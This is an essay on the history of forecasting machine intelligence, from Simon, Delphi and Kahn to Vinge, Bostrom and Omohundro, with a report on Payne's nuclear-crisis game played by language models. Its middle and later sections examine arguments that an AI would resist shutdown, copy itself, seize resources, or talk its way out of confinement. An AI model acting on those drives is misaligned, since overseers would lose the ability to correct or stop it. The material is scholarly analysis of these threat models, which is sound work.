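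### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how current AI systems behave as strategists in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

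Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were adapted from a ladder of escalation that Kahn published in 1965, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

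The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column should be read with care. They are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, so 7% would be one case and 14% would be two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. Payne writes in his main text that both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents that made an already extreme choice worse, but in some footnotes he describes them as choices. In one case, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them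 into a full exchange.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

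Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than conceding, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Wiener's article is also a reason to look at the tournament's scoring. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, and winning such a game is the victory on points he had warned about. The models had not learned their strategy by playing this game thousands of times, as his war machine would have, but they may still have played for the result the game rewarded.

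The study can't show how the same models would act with real weapons, and it doesn't test Wiener's worry about speed, because no human operator was there to step in. A high rate of nuclear use in a game also doesn't prove that people would have been more careful. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Rerunning Payne's scenarios with a rule that counts all-out war as a defeat for both sides would help show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scoring rule.

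## How did experts come to put dates on machine intelligence?

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with Allen Newell, and it appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In it, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A digital computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it.
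- A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the argument behind Simon's predictions. Operations research had dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, but most of an executive's decisions aren't like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of an educational system. Simon said that researchers were learning how people use heuristics to solve such problems and how to make computers do the same. Besides the Logic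 Theorist, his examples included a program that learned to tell two letters apart, one that designed small electric motors and one that composed music at the University of Illinois. He warned that there were still very few successful examples.

Simon also made a wider claim, but gave no date for it. He said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is an early forecast of something like AGI, but not of superintelligence, because machines could fulfil it by attempting everything people attempt and doing it no better than they do.

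### Bellman's objection

Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming, worked at RAND, as Newell did. He replied in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), advising anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time to follow a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The name was probably a pun on the principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming.

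The joke has a serious basis, since a single machine can disprove the claim that machines will never do something, but nobody can disprove a prediction that they eventually will. Simon and Newell had at least put dates on their four forecasts, though not on their wider claim. Bellman later followed his own advice by forecasting a complete solution to checkers by 1975, but it did not arrive until 2007.

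His main complaint was about words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote him as calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what the terms mean. In the same issue, Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* responded to three charges: that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. To the charge of irresponsibility, they replied that they meant by "think", "learn" and "create" exactly what people mean when they describe human behaviour.

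That answer is clear, but it made their position harder to defend. A child who has learned to tell an O from an A can usually learn the rest of the alphabet in the same way, and will recognise the letters on a cereal box. The programs of 1957 each did only one thing. Someone who hears that a machine "learns" is likely to assume it can do what the child can, which is presumably what worried Bellman.

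### What became of the four forecasts

Chess is the easiest to date, because Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline.

The forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem is harder to judge. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a very large number of cases, but they had worked out the strategy themselves. Twenty years later William McCune's program EQP itself found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though a person had posed the question. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still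 have to decide whether a theorem is important, since a checked proof shows only that it is true, but it would now be strange to insist that the forecast failed rather than came true decades late.

Nobody can put a firm date on the music forecast, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to approve, or how many. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. That is impressive, but the audience was identifying a composer, which doesn't show that critics found considerable aesthetic value in the work.

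Psychologists were slow to adopt the computer as a model of the mind. Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute this partly to the computers of the time. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder supported the new approach, ran its computer for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and its staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance. In 1969 the centre was still running no simulations of thinking. The idea spread in the late 1970s, once researchers had their own computers, but many theories in psychology are still verbal or statistical, so it remains doubtful that most of the field adopted it.

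When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask Simon for the source of the chess prediction, Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. "Some people never seem to learn," he added (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He had a point about the direction, since computers did move into all four fields, but the date also mattered to someone deciding in 1958 whether to train as a mathematician.

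### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960), a psychologist working on computers, conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people consider their own. He was interested in the time before that. He cited a study group on the Air Force's research needs, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Licklider allowed five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it before 1980. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, but he expected those years to be the most creative in history.

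The study group estimated that such machines would not arrive before 1980. This was a lower limit, so their absence in 1980 did not by itself make the estimate wrong.

Licklider's evidence for partnership with computers came from observing his own work in 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent hours converting six experiments on speech and noise into comparable figures, but needed only seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample. If his figure is right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would let him work 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other 15%, or from attempting problems he had avoided because they involved too much clerical work.

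In Licklider's partnership, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, at least in the early years, and would deal with very unlikely events. The computer would retrieve data, test models and draw graphs. Nobody could yet work with a computer this way. If a commander formulated a problem today, he would see a programmer tomorrow and wait a week for 47 seconds of computing, and the battle would be over before he got the answer. Computers were also too fast and too expensive to serve one person at a time, so Licklider wanted many users to share each one, and pictured a network of "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years.

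This forecast proved fairly accurate, partly because Licklider helped make it come true. In 1962 he took charge of computing research at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, where he funded the shared computers he had said were necessary.

### The Delphi method

Simon and Newell gave their own predictions, and Licklider borrowed one group's estimate. At RAND, Olaf Helmer wanted a systematic way to combine many experts' judgements. In 1959, he and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that expert judgement is legitimate evidence in fields without a good theory. But a committee may follow its most senior or most talkative member, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public.

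The Delphi method keeps the experts apart. In outline, it works like this:

1. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire, which the expert answers alone.
2. They work out the median, which has half the answers on each side of it, and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters.
3. They send these figures back, often with the reasons that dissenters gave, and ask everyone to reconsider.
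4. They repeat this until the answers settle or the organisers give up.

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey first tried the Delphi method in the early 1950s on a bombing problem. They asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, but after several rounds they had narrowed to a few hundred. Secrecy delayed publication until 1963. The experiment showed that the method could bring experts closer to agreement, but nobody ever learned the right number, so there was no way to tell whether their estimates had become more accurate.

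The next study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), covered the future in general. It had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer asked about 150 people to take part, and 82 answered, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

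The science panel began by listing inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which gave 49 items. In the second round, each member divided the probability of each item among a series of periods. The organisers used these probabilities to find the year by which each member thought the item had an even chance of happening. They told the panel where it agreed and asked for reasons where it didn't. The table tracks two of the science panel's items and one of the automation panel's, with quartiles in brackets.

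| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Different wording | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

The median forecast date for personality drugs moved 67 years in two rounds. Gordon and Helmer had changed the wording of the questions during the study, and some panel members had dropped out while others joined. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that clearer questions had helped to narrow the range of forecasts, but they were even less certain why the median had moved.

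### An IQ of 150 by 1990

The automation panel's machine had to "comprehend" a standard IQ test, which the last questionnaire defined as only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. Like Turing's game, the criterion concerned performance and left out consciousness. The organisers had used a vaguer wording before they settled on an IQ test, and the upper quartile of the panel's estimates for that version was "never".

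The panel agreed unusually closely on the final version. Across the study, when the median date for an event was *x* years away, the quartiles were about two-thirds of *x* and five-thirds of *x* away. The median date for this event was 1990, 26 years away, so the usual pattern would put the quartiles at 1981 and 2007, a range of 26 years. The panel's range was only 16 years. Gordon and Helmer included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the world in 2000.

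By 2000, no program could read an ordinary IQ test and score anywhere near 150. Systems that can read a printed question with its diagram arrived in the 2020s. By then, an IQ score had become a poor test of machine intelligence, because the questions may have been in a model's training data and the scoring compares a person with other people of the same age.

The science panel also considered an item much closer to superintelligence, about computing machines becoming "the most significant source of intelligence on earth". The consensus was that this would not happen for decades, if ever, and the organisers saw no need to explore it further. The item is missing from the final chart of scientific breakthroughs, which includes telepathy, anti-gravity and the breeding of intelligent apes for low-grade labour. The experts RAND invited had considered machines overtaking people in 1964, a year before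 Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

Both panels also considered a "symbiosis" of human and computer, but they meant a direct electrical link to the brain, which Licklider had not proposed. Panelists disagreed widely about when, or whether, it would arrive. The science panel's median date was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and never, and the automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600.

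Gordon and Helmer were frank about their method's faults. Many questions were ambiguous, not every expert knew about every item, and they had not pressed hard enough for minority reasons. One panellist raised a deeper problem, that publishing a forecast might change what it forecasts. They answered with some mathematics. Let *f*(*x*) be the true probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. An honest forecaster needs a number for which

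*f*(*x*) = *x*.

Suppose that optimism about a machine attracts money, so that announcing a probability *x* makes the true probability *f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*. Announcing 10% makes the true figure 25%, but announcing 40% leaves it at 40%. As long as *f* has no sudden jumps, there is at least one number that remains correct after it is announced. A forecast can therefore be accurate even if announcing it affects the outcome, though a forecaster would have to know *f* to find the number. After writing their version, Gordon and Helmer discovered that Simon had published a more detailed one for election forecasts in 1954.

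They "emphatically" did not accept that publishing their panels' answers might affect history. But Helmer soon became interested in that possibility. *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a talk he gave three years later, was about the part that technological forecasts play in shaping society.

### Scenarios

Herman Kahn preferred scenarios to median estimates. A scenario is a step-by-step account of imagined events that shows how a situation could come about and where someone could have changed its course. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, credit Kahn with pioneering the technique at RAND and cite *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener (not Norbert Wiener, who wrote *Cybernetics*). When the book came out in 1967, Kahn had left RAND six years earlier and was running the Hudson Institute.

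Kahn and Wiener started from a "surprise-free" projection, which continues present trends, and then described variations on it. They knew that a future without surprises would be very surprising. They noted that a rough measure of computer performance had been rising tenfold every two or three years. Over the 33 years to 2000, that rate would multiply performance by at least 10¹¹, and they thought a change of this size would make existing ideas about the limits of computers obsolete. They expected computers to match or surpass some of the most human-seeming intellectual abilities by the end of the century, perhaps including creative ones. They wrote that finding out computers could not do this would be one of the century's most important discoveries.

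This forecast is more careful than the IQ item, and harder to judge. If a machine that beats the world chess champion counts as surpassing people in "some" abilities, Kahn and Wiener were right three years before their deadline.

Scenarios became popular in business after Royal Dutch Shell used them to deal with the oil crisis of 1973 better than its rivals did. They help planners prepare for events that are plausible but not necessarily likely, and the main danger in reading them is mistaking plausibility for likelihood. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. Yet detail makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those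 asked about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason, even though a break for any reason includes one following an invasion.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising, a scenario game in which players act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. Their paper draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and cooperation was hard. These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players had to follow the designers' rules about AI progress. The game can help officials rehearse a crisis, but it can't predict when one will happen.

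The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, also extrapolates a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if each doubling takes four months, and two years if it takes seven. The trend does not show what task length would mean that a machine was better than people at everything, so forecasters still have to judge that themselves.

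### What a median is worth

Surveys today mostly skip Delphi's repeated rounds but still report medians. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050, which together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, gave a date of 2047.

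The wording of a question affects forecasts as much as it did in 1964. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave an even chance of the same for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one from the question.

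Pooling does remove some kinds of error. Suppose 15 experts, about as many as answered each of Gordon and Helmer's questionnaires, are each typically wrong by 20 years. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by 20/√15, or about 5 years. In general, if *s* is one expert's typical error, *n* the number of experts and *r* the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

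*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 experts' average is still wrong by 14.6 years, and a million experts would only reduce that to 14.1. Experts in one field read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Delphi can increase the correlation, since everyone sees the group's median after the first round. The automation panel's narrow range for the IQ machine was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

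Dalkey later tested the method on almanac questions, whose answers could be checked, and found that anonymous feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not. This result may not apply to forecasts of AGI. People answering almanac questions can pool what they partly remember, such as the rough length of a river, but forecasters have no memory of AGI's arrival to pool because it hasn't happened yet.

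Forecasters can check their accuracy on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, whereas Simon and Newell overestimated it in 1957. Moving the 2050 date closer in response is reasonable only if the experts are wrong about AGI for the same reason they were wrong about benchmark scores. A panel can underestimate how fast scores will rise and still overestimate how much the benchmarks measure.

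## How did these ideas reach the authors who made superintelligence a subject?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, prepared his paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

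### From Good to Vinge

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought Good had understood the runaway but not its worst consequences. Such a machine would no more be humanity's tool, he wrote, than people are the tools of rabbits. (The comparison is weaker than it looks, because rabbits didn't design people.)

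Vinge's main addition was the idea of a limit on prediction. He took the word "singularity" from Ulam's recollection of von Neumann and used it for the point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. He said science-fiction writers had noticed this limit first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended at "an opaque wall across the future". He also added other routes to superhuman intelligence: computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain.

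Vinge didn't expect anyone to keep a superhuman intelligence locked up. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and thought the prisoner would eventually offer helpful advice that would also set it free. But he called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would reach a single human insight. That doubt also counts against Good's best argument for ultraintelligence, which was the speed of electronics.

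Vinge used little else from Good's paper. He left out its theory of meaning and its theory of subassemblies, which Good had hoped would "take more of the magic out of the brain". To date the singularity, he needed only a trend in hardware, for which he relied on *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

Experts disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of 10 to 40 years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand, and a few others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would close in 20 years and the larger one in 66. Vinge acknowledged that if the larger figure was right, there might never be a singularity.

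### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Vinge's idea of the singularity spread among transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through technology. In September 1998, members of an email list run by the Extropians, a transhumanist group, argued about the idea for two weeks. A selection of 15 posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes two by Vinge and two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19. Two years later Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute.

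Good had wanted a docile machine, but Yudkowsky was more concerned with what goals the machine would have. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) traces the division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. Pueyo objects that this division turns a political problem into a technical one. In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to Good's argument in a long report on how much a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself.

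Bostrom published his first definition of superintelligence in a 1998 paper, before the Singularity Institute existed, so he did not simply follow Yudkowsky. The paper, like Vinge's, argued largely from hardware and used an estimate of Moravec's. Bostrom quoted Good's paragraph in his 2014 book, and in the passage on Bookmate he suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom kept Good's condition that the machine be docile, but the version on organism.earth stops just before it. Gizmodo calls the paragraph a "simple and elegant proof", although Good never proved that the gains would continue.

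Bostrom deliberately left out Good's neural machine. His definition, quoted in full in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented". This made the argument more general, and readers could accept it without a theory of how the machine would think.

Neither Good's paragraph nor Vinge's wall explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Yudkowsky's premise that AIs are "not automatically nice" on the grounds that no creature is, and certainly not people. He accepted only that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerous, mainly because governments would build some that way on purpose. To answer him, Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect similar harm from machines with many different goals. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already offered one, based on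 expected utility.

### From a theorem to a design

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with a person whose preferences were consistent and showed that a utility function could describe them. AI textbooks turned this around. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook since 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected score, given what it has observed. The designer supplies the utility function *u*, and the agent then looks for the action *a* that maximises

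Σ *P*(*s* | *a*, *e*) × *u*(*s*),

where *e* is the evidence so far and the sum runs over every possible outcome *s*. A description of someone's choices had become a specification for a machine. Pueyo quotes two computer scientists, David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic *homo economicus*".

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) asked what harm could come from a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he answered, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the argument in a short form:

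1. A powerful enough system will change its own program when that serves its goals.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so the system will remove them.
3. A system with consistent preferences behaves as if it maximises expected utility.
4. Such a system will protect itself and its utility function, and gather resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way.

The theorem supports only the claim that a consistent system behaves like a maximiser. Everything else needs a separate argument.

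To argue that inconsistent preferences are wasteful, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. A rival could charge this person for every trip. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the first example came from RAND.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the rank. The head of department offers him a series of swaps at $25 each. Mr S. accepts each one because he prefers the new post, and after three swaps he is back where he started and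 $75 poorer. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues credit Norman Dalkey "of the Rand Corporation", who had also helped to start the Delphi method, with inspiring the example. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already described the general idea in 1926, when he pointed out that a clever bookmaker can exploit inconsistent betting odds.

### Does a machine have to be consistent?

Mr S. might protect himself by looking ahead. If he knows that the swaps lead back to the start, he can refuse one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson answers this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a trap that works on people who look ahead. In the version applied to Mr S., he already has the full professorship, and the head asks for $25 to leave him alone. If he refuses, the head will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post.

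Mr S. reasons backwards. If he were offered the assistant post, he would accept it, because he prefers it to the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant professor, and he would choose associate. So if he refuses to pay now, he will end up as an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor with $25 less, so he pays to keep the job he already had. Gustafsson finds convincing arguments of this kind for every axiom he needs except continuity, for which he finds only an argument that nearly works.

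This is a good argument that Mr S. is irrational, but whether an AI would end up rational depends on whether anyone is likely to exploit it and on how much effort consistency takes. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent which doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or which never bets, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro replies in effect that a self-improving machine would consider every possible way of being exploited, including ones that no rival has tried. But he adds that it would do so only if the repair didn't take too many resources, and Simon's idea of bounded rationality suggests that it often would.

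*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar gap. Omohundro cites people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, so the many people who don't try to improve should count as evidence against it. In the talk, he proceeded "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". The argument has nevertheless lasted, and Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, identifies Omohundro's papers and a 2019 piece by Yudkowsky as the argument's inspiration.

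### Which goals lead to power

Even if an AI maximises expected utility, whether it resists being switched off depends on what its utility function measures. Suppose three chess robots could each win 1,000 more games by staying on, and resisting works half the time.

| What the robot's utility function counts | Complies | Resists |
|---|---|---|
| Every future win | 0 | 500 |
| Only the game it has just won | 1 | 1 |
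| Obeying an order to switch off | 1 | 0 |

All three satisfy the theorem, but only the robot that counts future wins has a reason to resist. Omohundro's conclusion therefore needs the extra assumption that the machine's goal concerns the state of the world some way into the future and that nothing in that goal favours obedience.

Limiting the goal is less safe than the table suggests. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine and nothing else would serve its goal better, it never has a reason to stop. The robot whose goal covers only the last game might likewise stay switched on to make sure it won.

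A different objection is that a chess program can't represent its off switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University, argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. More computing power would help the program find better chess moves, but the moves it searches don't include stopping the operator.

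Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play chess when it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, though members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

I think both are right, but about different machines. Deep Blue could not have defended its power supply however fast it ran. Omohundro was writing about systems that act in the world and can predict the effects of their actions, and an AI agent that can run commands on a computer is much closer to that kind of system. Asking what a system can represent and do is more useful here than asking whether it maximises anything.

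Omohundro's one-sentence version doesn't mention the theorem, and neither does the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on that site, argues that matter and energy help with almost every goal, and that "you can't fetch coffee when you're dead". Leaving out the theorem improves the argument, because a machine with slightly inconsistent preferences would still have a reason to stay on if it had a long-term goal, and a perfectly consistent one might have no reason at all.

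### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's 2012 paper separated two ideas that Omohundro had combined. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost anything. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

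Together the theses are a partial answer to Vinge. People may be unable to guess a superintelligence's plans, but they can still predict some of what it will try to get.

The expected-utility theorem allows any goal, so it fits the orthogonality thesis well, but it doesn't prove it. Someone could object that a truly intelligent being would recognise that counting sand is pointless, or would discover moral facts and act on them. Bostrom replies that by "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

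That reply works, but it limits what the thesis shows. With intelligence defined this way, a brilliant sand-counter is possible, but the thesis doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom admits in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may be hard to produce in practice. The likelihood of a dangerous goal depends on how people build and train the machine, which the thesis doesn't cover.

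Bostrom went further than Omohundro on resources. He argued that a machine able to build self-copying spacecraft, which he called von Neumann probes, could settle much of the universe by launching just one. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the extra matter to build defences, or computers to improve its plans. He allowed that an agent without such efficient technology might not find expansion worthwhile, and that one that arrived late might find that rivals had taken everything.

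### Novels and mailing lists

Science fiction's influence is easier to trace in Vinge's essay than military strategy's. Nine of his 30 listed sources are stories or novels, including two of his own. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge considered what would follow if AI research succeeded, and listed Good's paper alongside *The End of Man?*, a 1960s novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén.

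Samuel Butler isn't on Vinge's list, but his ideas may have reached Vinge indirectly through Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which Vinge cites for its ban on machines that imitate the human mind. In the novel, the ban follows a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, which many readers take as a reference to Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. Turing's debt to Butler is much better documented.

Bostrom uses pulp fiction to warn against expecting an AI to have human motives. He quotes Yudkowsky on old magazine covers in which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist made the same mistake by assuming that an alien would share human tastes.

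Boucher and McAvan's *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* collects praise from today's AI executives for Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a society run by mostly benevolent superintelligent Minds. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future after AGI, and Elon Musk has named rockets after things in it. Boucher and McAvan think Banks gave these men a ready-made way to describe and justify what they built, but don't claim that the novels determined it. That caution is sensible, because praise for a book shows only that someone enjoyed it, and people often find a novel that suits an ambition they already have.

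### What came through RAND

O'Sullivan is right that Yudkowsky and Bostrom built on Good, but the people and citations that link them to him have little connection to RAND. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom had not been on RAND's staff, and none of Vinge's 30 sources is a RAND publication. Moravec worked at the university where Newell and Simon taught, but Vinge took a hardware trend from him and nothing about heuristics. The institutions that mattered most to this group were science-fiction magazines, an email list and, later, Oxford.

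RAND contributed more to the mathematics. Dalkey's example helped start the literature on money pumps, and Omohundro's argument depends on the same idea, although he credits von Neumann and later economists rather than anyone at RAND. Russell and Norvig use Bellman's equation for agents that must plan several steps ahead, and Bellman developed it while working at RAND. Expected utility came from Princeton. Vinge could have written the same essay without RAND, but Russell and Norvig would have needed another source for one of their main tools.

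## Which ideas from nuclear strategy reappear in arguments about superintelligence?

A government that expects someone to build a superintelligence can try to build it first, stop its rivals from building it, or agree with them on limits. Nuclear strategists faced similar choices, and writers on AI now borrow the strategists' terms and sometimes their mathematics. Several of these writers work at RAND.

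### The race

At the start of the 1960s Paul Armer, who ran RAND's computing department, wrote "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" to win a fairer hearing for AI research. RAND was also studying Soviet work on cybernetics and computing. Edward Feigenbaum (1961), a former student of Simon's, reported to the Air Force in *Soviet cybernetics and computer sciences, 1960* on what he had seen while visiting Moscow for a congress on automatic control. Levien and Maron (1964) wrote *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* as an introduction to the subject, partly for officials and military readers who had noticed the intense Soviet interest in it.

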